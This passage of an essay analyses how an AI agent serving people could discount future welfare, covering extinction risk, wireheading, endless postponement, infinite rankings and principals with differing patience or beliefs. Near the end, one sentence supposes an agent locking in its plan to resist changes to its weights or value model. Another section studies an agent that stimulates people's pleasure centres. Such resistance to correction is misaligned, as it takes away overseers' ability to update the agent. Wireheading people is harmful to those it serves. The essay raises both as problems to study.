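A discount rate is a crude remedy, though, because it applies to small sacrifices as well as large ones. An agent with γ = 0.99 would refuse to inconvenience one person slightly today to prevent equal inconvenience to a million people in 1,500 years. If the problem is that a sacrifice is too large, it makes more sense to limit sacrifices. The philosopher J. Paul Kelleher proposes something similar for governments, which would set δ to zero in the welfare calculation and deal with unfair burdens on the present through a separate process. Freeman and Groom reply that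 a modest δ may be a rough safeguard if that process is unreliable. This reply is weaker for a machine if its designers can write a limit on present sacrifices into its instructions, but they would have to choose the limit and make sure the agent kept to it.

Freeman and Groom also describe a choice between building a hospital now and building an identical one in 140 years. With no growth, no risk and a δ of zero, a planner is indifferent between the two, which seems odd. With a δ of 0.5%, the planner prefers the hospital now, but is about indifferent between one hospital now and two in 140 years. Much of the oddity probably comes from things the example rules out. A real hospital that opens sooner might treat 140 more years' worth of patients, and a promise to build one in the next century might not be kept.

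### Avoiding infinite sums

A welfare level of 1 every year forever adds up to infinity, and so does a level of 2. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the totals are 100 and 200, so the agent can tell that the second is better. In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans proved a more general result about rankings of infinite streams of welfare. If such a ranking varies continuously, responds to improvements at every date and meets some further conditions, it must give priority to earlier gains in at least some cases. Arrow called this a "crushing answer" to those who wanted no discounting, though Chichilnisky and colleagues think Koopmans had in mind a consumer planning their own spending, not a society planning for other people.

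A designer can't choose γ from the need for finite sums alone, because 0.97 and 0.999999 both make the sums finite. (A γ as close to 1 as 0.999999 can cause other problems, such as endless postponement.) Chichilnisky and colleagues show that the expected sum of everyone's welfare is finite without any pure time preference if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and each life's welfare has upper and lower limits. Everyone who exists then counts equally.

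### What experts recommend

The two best-known rates for discounting welfare come from climate economics. The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government led by Nicholas Stern, used 0.1% a year. DICE-2023, a model of the economy and climate by Lint Barrage and William Nordhaus, uses 1%. Welfare 300 years ahead keeps 74% of its weight at the Stern Review's rate and 5% at DICE-2023's.

Stern's 0.1% is an allowance for extinction, so his pure time preference is really zero. Barrage and Nordhaus chose their parameters partly to make their model's rates of return match those in financial markets. Freeman and Groom consider market rates a useful check, but note that matching them can't distinguish a high δ from mistakes about growth, risk or taxes. Market prices may also give unborn generations less influence than a planner would want.

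Surveys show that experts are divided about δ. Freeman and Groom ran the newest survey in early 2026. It was open to anyone, and they also invited experts to take it.

| Who answered | When | Answers on δ | Median δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2014 | 180 | 0.5% |
| Philosophers | 2016–17 | 14 | 0% |
| All respondents to the British review | 2026 | 68 | 0.5% |
| Invited experts among them | 2026 | 9 | 0.1% |

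The 2026 median may partly reflect the questionnaire, which told respondents that the government's current figure was 0.5% before asking for theirs. The groups of philosophers and invited experts are also very small. Only 15 of the 29 philosophers in the earlier survey gave any numbers, and many were uncomfortable with reducing the question to a few parameters. The research centre CETEx recommended a δ of zero in its submission to the British review, but Freeman and Groom kept 0.5%.

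Nesje and colleagues found much more agreement on the overall discount rate for goods, with a mean of 2.27% among both economists and philosophers. But this doesn't imply agreement about γ. The philosophers tended to choose a lower δ and had a higher median η, and these differences roughly cancelled out in the Ramsey formula. When an agent's reward already measures welfare, only δ is left, so the disagreement about it remains.

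Small differences in δ also matter far more for an agent whose actions affect the distant future than for a government deciding whether to build a hospital. At a δ of 0.5%, welfare a thousand years from now gets less than 1% of the weight of the same welfare today. Freeman and Groom recommend that, for effects more than 125 years away, the Treasury stop relying on a standard rate and analyse welfare explicitly.

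### The chance that the future never arrives

If humanity has a constant yearly chance h of extinction, the chance that anyone is still alive after t years is (1 − h)^t. Setting γ to 1 − h therefore makes γ^t, the weight on welfare in year t, equal to the chance that people will be alive then. Chichilnisky and colleagues call this "extinction discounting" and defend it as fair, since everyone counts equally if they exist.

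Freeman and Groom calculate that Stern's rate of 0.1% a year implies a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century, while a rate of 1% implies a 63% chance. They warn against confusing extinction with ordinary mortality. About 1% of the British population dies each year, but others are born, and a planner who counts everyone equally has no reason to discount their welfare.

An agent that maximises expected reward may not need to discount for extinction. If it models the risk of extinction and gives years without people a reward of zero, its expected reward already includes that risk. At a 1% yearly risk, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving a century, so welfare in 100 years gets 37% of the weight of welfare today. Adding a discount factor of γ = 0.99 counts the same risk twice and reduces that weight to 13%.

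Putting the extinction risk into γ instead causes worse problems if the agent's actions change that risk. Suppose the risk is 0.2% a year, and designers set γ to 0.998 and leave extinction out of the agent's model. The agent can carry on as before, make people safer but somewhat worse off, or make them better off in a way that endangers everyone.

| Plan | Welfare per year | Yearly extinction risk | Score with γ fixed at 0.998 | Score with the risk modelled |
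|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1 | 0.2% | 500 | 500 |
| Safer | 0.9 | 0.1% | 450 | 900 |
| Riskier | 1.1 | 1% | 550 | 110 |

If γ is fixed, the agent chooses the riskier plan because it counts the extra welfare but not the extra danger. If it models the risk and doesn't discount, it chooses the safer plan. Freeman and Groom accept a hazard rate as a shortcut only for a small, constant risk that policy doesn't affect, and a superintelligent agent could hardly treat extinction as that kind of risk.

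The shortcut also fails if the risk changes for other reasons. If it stays at 0.2% a year for a century and then falls to 0.01%, humanity can expect about 8,300 more years, compared with 500 if it never falls. Uncertainty about the risk has a similar effect. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the expected future lasts 5,050 years. Using the average of the two risks would give only 198 years, because nearly all the expected years come from the possibility that the risk is low.

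Modelling the risk directly solves these problems but may bring back infinite sums. Chichilnisky and colleagues need the expected number of future people to be finite, so the chance of extinction has to build up fast enough to outweigh population growth. A capable agent might reduce the risk too quickly for that to happen. If it kept the risk at 0.1% a year for the first century and then halved it every century, humanity would have about an 82% chance of surviving forever. Even with a constant population, the expected number of future people would then be infinite, and so would the expected sum of welfare if their lives were good.

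## Long horizons, short-term pleasure and endless postponement

Hibbard wanted γ close to 1 partly to stop the machine from giving people quick pleasures that make them unhappy later. In 2005 Hibbard based this on what the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl called the paradox of hedonism, which is that people find happiness through some meaning or purpose beyond their own pleasure and not by striving for immediate pleasure. Hibbard explained the paradox in terms of reinforcement learning, saying that pleasure-seekers give too much weight to short-term rewards and have inaccurate models of what will make them happy in the long run. A machine with accurate models and a high γ would avoid both mistakes.

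### Pleasures with and without a later cost

Suppose a drug gives someone 10 units of welfare in the first year and 2 every year after that, while ordinary flourishing gives 5 a year. With a discount factor γ, the totals are 10 + 2γ/(1−γ) for the drug and 5/(1−γ) for flourishing. Multiplying both by 1−γ leaves 10 − 8γ and 5, so the agent drugs people only if γ is below 0.625. But a device that stimulates the brain's pleasure centres and gives 10 units every year, with no later cost, would score higher than flourishing at any γ.

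| γ | Drug | Flourishing | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.625 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 208 | 500 | 1,000 |

A horizon of less than three years is enough to rule out the drug, but if the harm comes later, the horizon has to be longer. For a drug that gives 10 a year for fifty years and nothing afterwards, γ must be above about 0.986, a horizon of roughly 70 years. No γ rules out the device, because its total is always twice that of flourishing.

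Frankl's paradox is about people who pursue pleasure themselves and fail to get it. It doesn't help here because a machine pursues pleasure on their behalf, and the better its model of the brain, the more likely it is to succeed.

On 7 June 2006, the day Hibbard posted the six conditions, the mailing-list member Robin Lee Powell suggested that the machine could leave people's pleasure centres on. The next day Hibbard pointed to psychologists' distinction between hedonic well-being (pleasure) and eudaimonic well-being (living well). Hibbard also asked why a machine that understood people's happiness as well as Powell did would do something to them that Powell could see they would not want.

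Powell replied that the machine could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead, and that it would aim only to make people happy, regardless of what they say they want. Hibbard answered that we recognise long-term life satisfaction in people who are active, have love and meaningful work, and enjoy good conversation, and that the machine would recognise it too. He added that it would also consider what people say, because that is a large part of how they express their emotions.

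Hibbard's answer changes the device's score, not the horizon. If a year on the device counts as 10, the device beats flourishing at every γ, and if it counts as 1, it loses at every γ, so the result in this case depends only on how welfare is defined. A hedonist can't give Hibbard's answer, because the pleasure is real. Someone who measures life satisfaction by asking people can't easily give it either, if the people on the device sincerely report a 10. The answer requires a definition of welfare that counts either somebody else's judgement or the person's own judgement from before the device was switched on. Hibbard's later design uses the person's own earlier judgement.

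Daswani and Leike propose a definition on which the device seems to lose its appeal for a different reason. They separate happiness from pleasure, and define happiness at step t as

r_t + γV′ − V

Here r_t is the pleasure received, V is the discounted total the person expected before this step, and V′ is the total they expect after it. A fully expected pleasure therefore adds nothing to happiness. Suppose a person with γ = 0.9 expects ordinary flourishing, so V is 50. In the device's first year, their happiness is 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 50 = 50. In every later year it is 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 100 = 0. If they take the drug and know what it does, their happiness in the first year is 10 + 0.9 × 20 − 50 = −22, although that is their most pleasurable year. Daswani and Leike give the similar example of Alice, who feels intense pleasure after each injection in a drug trial but is unhappy, because she infers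 from the pleasure that she is getting the harmful drug and not the placebo.

This fits the common finding that people return to their usual level of happiness after very good or bad events. The evidence for the formula itself is weaker. In data from a smartphone gambling experiment with 18,420 participants, the formula predicted reported happiness about as well as adding up the winnings did, and Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive.

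The definition also doesn't stop an agent from choosing the device. If the agent adds up this kind of happiness using the person's own γ, each later year's expectation is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves the discounted total of pleasure minus what the person expected at the start. The device scores 50, flourishing 0 and the drug −22, the same order as before.

### Saving for a later that never comes

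A high γ can also make an agent put benefits off for too long. Economists know this as a problem about saving. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save if it counts later enjoyment as fully as present enjoyment. The total would be infinite, so Ramsey assumed that enjoyment has a maximum, which he called Bliss. He then looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from Bliss, which can be finite. The best plan follows the rule

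saving per year × welfare from one more pound spent = Bliss − present welfare

In Ramsey's illustration, a family gets 3 units of welfare a year from spending £200 and 4 from spending £300, and reaches Bliss at 8. With an income of £500, it should save about £300. Spending one more pound, and so saving £299, would add about 1/60 of a unit but delay Bliss by 1/300 of a year. A year's delay loses 8 − 3 = 5 units, so this delay loses 5/300, also 1/60. Ramsey admitted that nobody would normally suggest saving so much. But the family saves 60% of its income rather than all of it, so giving the future full weight doesn't by itself lead to endless saving.

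Without a maximum level of welfare (Bliss), an agent may put off spending its resources forever. Suppose its resources would produce 100 units of welfare if it spent them all now, and that they grow by 2% a year. With a yearly discount factor of γ, each year of waiting multiplies their discounted value by 1.02γ. At γ = 0.97 this is less than 1, so the agent spends everything at once. At γ = 0.99 it is slightly more than 1, so the agent always gains by waiting another year and never spends. If welfare can't exceed 1,000 units, the agent with γ = 0.99 spends after 116 years, when almost everyone alive today will be dead. Hibbard's ratings have a maximum of 1, so an agent maximizing them wouldn't wait forever, but it could still wait a very long time.

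Koopmans called the endless case the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans modelled a growing economy, adding up welfare per head, and found that zero is the smallest discount rate for which a best path exists. An agent that adds up everyone's welfare can have an effective discount rate below zero even if its formula contains no discount rate. If the population grows by 1% a year, each year carries more weight than the one before, much as it would with a discount rate of −1%.

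Rendall (2018), in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, denies that people who gave the future equal weight could ever get trapped in endless saving. For Rendall, the main problem is that nobody can foresee the end of the world, so we can't use the undiscounted sum to decide how much to save. Rendall finds discounting a defensible response, but only together with a rule against risking catastrophe. Saving forever is never the best plan by an undiscounted sum, since never spending anything produces no welfare. But an agent can still end up saving forever if each year it only considers whether waiting one more year would be better.

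Committing to a date in advance doesn't fully solve this, because there may be no best date. The economist David Gale described a similar problem about eating a cake over an endless number of years. Suppose eating a share c of the cake in one year gives √c units of welfare. Dividing the cake equally over n years then gives √n in total, which is 10 for a hundred years and 100 for ten thousand. No equal division is best, because adding more years always increases the total, but dividing the cake over infinitely many years leaves nothing to eat in any of them. Discounting restores a best plan, but it depends heavily on γ. The first year's share is about 2% of the cake at γ = 0.99 and 0.2% at γ = 0.999.

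### Agents that wait

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives an even simpler case with no best policy. An agent gets a single reward of (k−1)/k when it first presses a button, where k is the step at which it does so. The reward is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Without discounting, waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing.

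With discounting, the best step at which to press is roughly the square root of the horizon. At γ = 0.99, steps 10 and 11 are equally good and the best, and at γ = 0.9999 the best are steps 100 and 101. The wait grows without limit as γ approaches 1, although the reward can never exceed 1. An agent that doesn't discount but looks only a fixed number of steps ahead does worse. If it looks two steps ahead, it finds at every step that waiting now and pressing at the next step beats pressing now, so it never presses.

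Another of Hutter's examples, from *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, concerns an agent that can take l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work. If it lives for 110 days, it should work for 10 and then rest for 100. Repeatedly working two days and resting four would give it only about 73 days of holiday. An agent that lives forever can always earn a longer holiday by working another day, so it never takes one. Hutter notes that for a finite lifetime the agent's behaviour is exactly what we want. Long delays aren't a fault in themselves if the benefit arrives and is worth the wait. For an agent that serves people, though, it matters whether those who waited live to enjoy it.

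Having the agent maximise its average reward over all time removes the need to choose γ but makes the problem worse, because no finite period affects an average over infinite time. A thousand years of misery followed by good lives forever has the same average as good lives throughout, so the agent has no reason to prevent the misery. The average may also not exist. If good eras with a reward of 1 alternate with bad eras with a reward of 0, and each era is twice as long as the last, the running average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds and never settles.

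Chichilnisky and colleagues call a rule like the average a "dictatorship of the future", because nothing that happens before some date can change how it ranks futures. The discounted sum has the opposite fault, which they call a "dictatorship of the present", because once it ranks one future above another, no change confined to sufficiently distant generations can reverse the ranking. They reject both and note that rules with neither fault are fairly easy to find, such as the discounted sum plus the long-run average.

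However, an agent with that combined rule can also put things off forever. Suppose a project lowers welfare by 5 units in one year and raises it by 0.04 units in every later year. At γ = 0.99, the later gains have a discounted total of 3.96, so the project lowers the discounted sum, but by less the later it begins. The long-run average rises by 0.04 no matter when the project begins. The agent should therefore carry out the project eventually, but at every date it does better to start later.

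Hutter also considers discounting in which the horizon grows with the agent's age. If the weight on step k is 1/(k(k+1)), then at step k half of the remaining weight falls within roughly the next k steps. Hutter compares this to people, who at age k rarely plan more than about k years ahead. The agent becomes more farsighted without abandoning its earlier plans. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) tested a similar form of discounting on a simulated agent, and the growing horizon affected when the agent chose to collect distant rewards. But this seems an arbitrary way to weight people's welfare, because the first step gets half of the total weight and a person's weight depends on how long the agent has been running when they live.

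### Ranking infinite futures

Several economists have tried to keep equal weights and compare infinite futures without adding each one up. In 1965 Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed the overtaking criterion, which ranks one future above another if the first's running total stays higher after some date. In the simplest case, it ranks 2 units a year forever above 1 unit a year forever.

It can't rank some pairs of futures. Suppose one future gives 3 units every year, and another gives 4, then 1, 5, 1, 5 and so on. The second is ahead by 1 after the first year, behind by 1 after the second, and so on, so neither overtakes the other. A more recent criterion uses the difference between the two discounted totals as γ approaches 1. Here the difference is (1−γ)/(1+γ), which shrinks to zero, so the two futures count as equally good. But this criterion can't compare a steady 0.5 a year with the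 good and bad eras that keep doubling in length, because which future is ahead keeps changing as γ approaches 1. Chichilnisky and colleagues point out that none of these criteria ranks every pair of futures or deals satisfactorily with Gale's cake. They also warn that an incomplete ranking can lead to unpredictable behaviour in a sequence of decisions.

An agent that maximises a number also cannot use the overtaking criterion as its objective. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proves that no function can score every infinite future in a way that matches the criterion's rankings. An agent could still use the criterion to compare policies two at a time.

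Their proof extends a result about two conditions that sound hard to reject. Equal treatment requires that swapping two generations' welfare levels leaves a future equally good. The Pareto principle requires that a future gets better if some generation gains and none loses. In 1965 Diamond showed that no ranking of infinite futures that varies continuously with people's welfare can meet both conditions. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed that no numerical function can meet both, even a discontinuous one. As with leximin, such a function would need more separate intervals of numbers than the number line can hold.

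If equal treatment covers swaps among infinitely many generations, no ranking of any kind can satisfy both equal treatment and the Pareto principle. Suppose every even-numbered generation has a good life and every odd-numbered one a bad life. Changing the first generation's life from bad to good makes this future better by the Pareto principle. But both versions contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, so rearranging the generations turns one into the other, and equal treatment requires ranking them as equally good.

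One way out is to weaken the Pareto principle. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) requires a higher score only when no generation loses and all but a finite number gain. It proves that a numerical function can combine this requirement with equal treatment if and only if the possible welfare levels contain no sequence that continues endlessly both upward and downward, as the integers do. A scale with a hundred levels meets this condition. A scale on which welfare can take any value between 0 and 1, like Hibbard's ratings, doesn't, because it contains the sequence …, ¼, ⅓, ½, ⅔, ¾, … For scales like that, rankings that satisfy both the weakened principle and equal treatment exist, but Dubey and Laguzzi show that nobody can construct one explicitly, so nobody could program one.

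Rounding welfare to a hundred levels would put an agent among the possible cases, but the function that Dubey and Laguzzi construct would guide it poorly. The function counts the generations at the lowest level, ranks the future with fewer of them higher, and compares the next level up only if there is a tie. A future with one generation at level 1 and all the others at 100 therefore ranks below a future with everyone at level 2. Once infinitely many generations are at the lowest level, the welfare of the others doesn't affect the score, so a future in which every generation is at level 1 scores the same as one in which generations alternate between levels 1 and 100.

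### Finite acts in an infinite world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew attention to a related problem with infinite populations. If the universe contains infinitely many people with good lives and infinitely many with bad ones, the totals of good and bad are both infinite. Saving a million people adds a finite amount, which doesn't change an infinite total. An agent that maximises the total welfare of the universe would then have no reason to do anything, a result known as infinitarian paralysis. Discounting over time, for example with γ at 0.99, doesn't solve this, because infinitely many people could be alive in the same year.

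The natural reply is to compare the differences that actions make. If two actions have the same effects except that one saves a million people on Earth, we can subtract everything they have in common and choose the one that saves the people. Tarsney and Wilkinson defend this approach in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*. They argue that, on many ways of extending total welfare to infinite worlds, we can reason as if only the part of the world we can predictably affect existed, provided that part is finite.

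They accept that in some improbable but physically possible scenarios, our actions predictably affect an infinite part of the far future, and they regard these scenarios as unsolved. Such scenarios are especially difficult for an agent that maximises expected value. If the agent assigns even a one-in-a-trillion chance that an action will produce infinite welfare, the action's expected value is infinite and outweighs any finite benefit. If two actions each have such a chance, both expected values are infinite, so the agent can't use them to prefer the action that is more likely to succeed.

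## When the people served differ in patience or in beliefs

So far, the agent has used one discount factor, γ, for everyone's welfare and one set of probabilities, but people differ in patience and in beliefs. If Ana would wait a year for a slightly larger benefit and Ben would not, an agent that serves them both has to combine their attitudes to time as well as their welfare. If it calculates each person's discounted total with that person's own discount factor and adds the totals, it may never carry out its own plans.

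### An agent that always starts tomorrow

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example with two objectives, work and play, which could also be two people's preferences. At each step the agent either works or plays. Playing earns 0.5 on the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. Working earns 0.3 on the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted totals.

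| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same four plans with the same values, so it plays again. It never starts working, which is the worst plan in the table.

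Today, the agent values playing tomorrow at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so it plans to work. Tomorrow, it will value playing at 0.5 and working at only 0.3, so it will play instead. An agent with either objective alone would stick to its plans, so the reversal comes from adding the two. Unlike the endless waiting of very patient agents, this reversal doesn't require a γ close to 1 or an infinite future.

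### Why no single discount factor works

Pitis proves that this problem doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Suppose we want the agent's ranking of plans to meet four conditions:

1. It satisfies the expected-utility axioms, as does each person's own ranking.
2. It is dynamically consistent, as is each person's own ranking. This means that today's preferences about what to do tomorrow match tomorrow's preferences.
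3. If everyone is indifferent between two plans, so is the agent.
4. The agent has a ranking for every possible combination of people's preferences, and each person's preferences can affect it.

No ranking meets all four conditions if people's discount factors can differ and the agent's preferences depend only on the present state and what follows from it.

By Harsanyi's theorem, the first and third conditions make the agent's value for any plan a weighted sum of people's values. Suppose two plans begin tomorrow. Ben is indifferent between them, but tomorrow Ana will value one of them 10 points more than the other. If Ana's weight is w, the agent will then value that plan 10w more. Today, Ana values it only 10γ_A more, where γ_A is her discount factor, so the agent values it 10wγ_A more. If the agent is dynamically consistent, today's difference also equals tomorrow's multiplied by the agent's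 own discount factor γ, which gives 10wγ. The two results match only if γ = γ_A. With two plans that differ only for Ben, the same steps give γ = γ_B. The agent must therefore share everyone's discount factor, which is impossible if Ana's and Ben's differ.

### A reward that depends on the past

Pitis's solution is to drop the assumption that the agent's reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. After every step, the agent multiplies each individual's weight by γ_i/γ, where γ_i is that individual's discount factor and γ is the agent's own. If γ is 0.9 in the work-and-play example, the weight on work stays at 1 and the weight on play falls to 0.56 after one step. Playing therefore earns 0.5 on the first day but only 0.28 on the second, while working still earns 0.3, so the agent plays once and then works, as it planned.

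The agent needs to store only one extra number per individual, not its whole history. If everyone's discount factor is constant, these numbers depend only on how long ago the agent started, so it needs only a clock. The theorem does not determine the agent's own discount factor γ. Pitis mentions the highest individual discount factor as one option, but calls the choice a normative question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

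### How the most patient person comes to dominate

These changing weights favour patient people. Suppose the agent starts with equal weights for Ana, whose yearly discount factor is 0.97, and Ben, whose factor is 0.99. After t years, their weights are 0.97^t and 0.99^t. The last column of the table gives the constant yearly discount that would produce the average of these two weights after t years.

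| Years from the start | Ben's share of the total weight | Equivalent yearly discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2.00% |
| 10 | 55% | 1.95% |
| 100 | 89% | 1.56% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 1.23% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 1.07% |

Economists know this pattern as a falling discount rate. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that a planner who doesn't know what interest rates will be centuries from now should average the possible discount factors, not the rates. In the distant future, the factors based on high rates are close to zero, so the lowest rate determines the average. Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, applied the idea to the opinions of 2,160 economists. Even if each believed in a constant rate, their disagreement made the combined rate fall significantly over time. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*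 (2025) calls the long-run result "a dictatorship of the patient".

Averaging discount factors is easier to justify when the interest rate is uncertain than when people differ in patience. Only one interest rate will turn out to be true, and a planner who doesn't yet know which has to allow for each possibility. But Ana's impatience and Ben's patience are both real, and no later discovery will show that one of them was right to use. Averaging their discount factors is a choice to weight them equally at the start, and it leaves Ana with almost no influence over the distant future.

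### When to start the clock

A falling discount rate can make the agent abandon its own plans if it measures delays afresh from each new day. In an example from *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011), Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. Together they choose between 10 units of welfare each today and 15 each tomorrow. Taking the 10 gives a total of 20 and waiting gives 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are one day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait. But when the day comes, they face the original choice again and take the 10.

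Jackson and Yariv prove that any rule for a group whose members differ in patience must be inconsistent over time if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't just follow one member. They also asked people in a laboratory to choose for others who had different discount factors. Three quarters of those choosing were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that this definition of consistency combines two requirements, that the group keeps to its plans and that it ranks possible futures the same way whatever the date. A group that gives up the second can still keep to its plans by changing its members' weights over time, using the same formula that Pitis later derived for agents. Millner and Heal add that the laboratory planners made only one-off choices, so the experiment couldn't show whether they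 would have abandoned a plan. Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, had already shown that a rule can respect unanimity, ignore the past and be consistent over time only under strict conditions. Such a rule can use a constant discount rate only if everyone shares that rate.

Whether the past should count depends on the case. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Impatient Ada spends hers quickly and patient Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who ignores the past and discounts welfare from the current date sees two equally deserving women with unequal savings, and takes money from Bertha to give to Ada. Most people would find this unfair to Bertha. A planner who adds up each twin's discounted welfare from the date of the inheritance, with constant weights, leaves Bertha's savings alone because Ada has already had her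 share of the enjoyment.

### Giving later generations a say

Both twins were there when the clock started. People born a century after an agent's launch were not, yet a perfectly consistent agent would still follow the preferences that people had on its first day. Pitis objects that a generation should not be stuck with its ancestors' preferences, and proposes a compromise called historical discounting. After each step, an individual's weight becomes

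η × (old weight × γ_i/γ) + (1 − η) × (starting weight for the current generation)

The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the original plan binds the agent. At η = 1 the agent keeps to the plan forever, and at η = 0 it treats every step as the first. If γ is 0.9 in the work-and-play example, the agent works from the second day for any η above 0.9. At η = 0.95, the weight on play settles at about 0.11 instead of shrinking towards zero. With the same η and a γ of 0.99, Ana's weight would never fall below 72% of Ben's.

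Pitis also calculates what happens if the tastes of the agent's principals change gradually over the first ten steps, until they value play only as a treat once every ten steps. The last column shows the value of the agent's behaviour according to their preferences at the first step.

| η | What the agent does | Value by first-step preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
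| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 | 3.105 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.9, the first decision-makers lose only 3% of the value they could have had, and later ones get their occasional play. The first decision-makers care so little about distant steps that they lose almost nothing by giving up control of them. They would lose more if everyone's discount factor were close to 1, as Hibbard wants the agent's to be. An agent that can foresee changes in its weights may also have a reason to lock in its current plan before the weights change, much like an agent that resists updates to its model of people's values.

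### People who disagree about the facts

Differences in belief can also shift the weights. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour itself.

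If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs, so both prefer this bet. A robot with fixed weights can't give them both an expected 27. If one person's weight is more than twice the other's, the robot always gives that person the whole cake. Otherwise, splitting the cake is always at least as good as anything else.

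Critch and Russell prove that an agent must do two things if its policy can't be improved for one person, by that person's own beliefs, without becoming worse for the other by theirs. It must judge each person's prospects with that person's own model of the world, and it must multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that their beliefs gave to everything the agent has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. If they had disagreed less, with each only 60% sure of their colour, giving Alice the whole cake would score 18 and the robot would split it.

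Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind and tested it on a simulated frozen lake. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed a fifth of its moves fail. The agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the first principal's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight successes, that weight had grown about sixfold and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a second run, the first move failed. The first principal had believed this was impossible, so the first principal's weight fell to zero.

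These shifts quickly become extreme. If Alice assigns a probability of 60% to each of 50 observations and Bob assigns 50%, Alice's weight becomes about 9,100 times Bob's. An agent that observes the whole world could give Bob almost no weight within a day. Desai and colleagues found that when the agent shifted priority away from a principal, that principal's expected reward dropped sharply, and they noted that such a principal might be tempted to end the cooperation.

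The obvious reply is that the agent should use its own probabilities, which may be much better informed. Alice and Bob can't both be right to expect 27. The bet produces 30 units in total whatever the colour, while splitting the cake produces 40. If the robot knows that both colours are equally likely, it knows the bet gives each of them only 15 on average. Pitis similarly argues that settling such bets gives socially worse results when the agent is better informed than its principals, and suggests working towards shared probabilities.

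Critch and Russell, however, want rival nations to prefer a shared AI to a race to build separate ones, and each nation will judge an agreement by its own beliefs. They also assume that the parties know one another's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice trusted the robot's probabilities, she would adopt them and lose interest in the bet, so the reply doesn't help with people who distrust the robot.

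The reply still seems right for an agent whose purpose is to promote welfare. People may fairly accept a bet in order to reach an agreement, but being wrong about the colour of a cake doesn't make Bob's toothache hurt any less. Hibbard's acting agent already works this way, since it makes all its predictions with a single model of the world.

### Whose patience should the agent use?

Pitis raises the possibility of an "objective" time preference that would replace individuals' own, as the agent's probabilities replace their beliefs. If the agent used one γ for everyone, the impossibility would disappear. But events can show whose beliefs were more accurate, and nothing comparable can show that Ana is too impatient, so overruling her takes an ethical argument.

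Overruling people can also mean missing exchanges that they would all welcome. Suppose Ada and Bertha have yearly discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, each is due one unit of goods this year and one next year, and each unit of goods gives one unit of welfare. Ada values her two units at 1.5 and Bertha hers at 1.9. If Ada gives Bertha next year's unit in return for 0.7 of a unit now, Ada's total rises to 1.7 and Bertha's to 2.1. An agent that adds up their welfare with a γ of 0.9 for both sees no gain in the exchange, because the total is 3.8 either way.

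The case for respecting impatience is much weaker when it harms other people. Millner and Heal imagine a country that finds enough oil to pay for public goods for generations. Some citizens want to use it up quickly, and others want to save more for later generations. A planner following Millner and Heal's "pure" normative approach would add up the lifetime welfare of everyone ever born, using each person's private discount factor for their own welfare, and would ignore citizens' opinions about how much later generations matter. Millner and Heal doubt that living citizens would choose this way, because citizens are more likely to combine their own opinions and let the next generation do the same. Designers could still build an agent to follow the normative approach.

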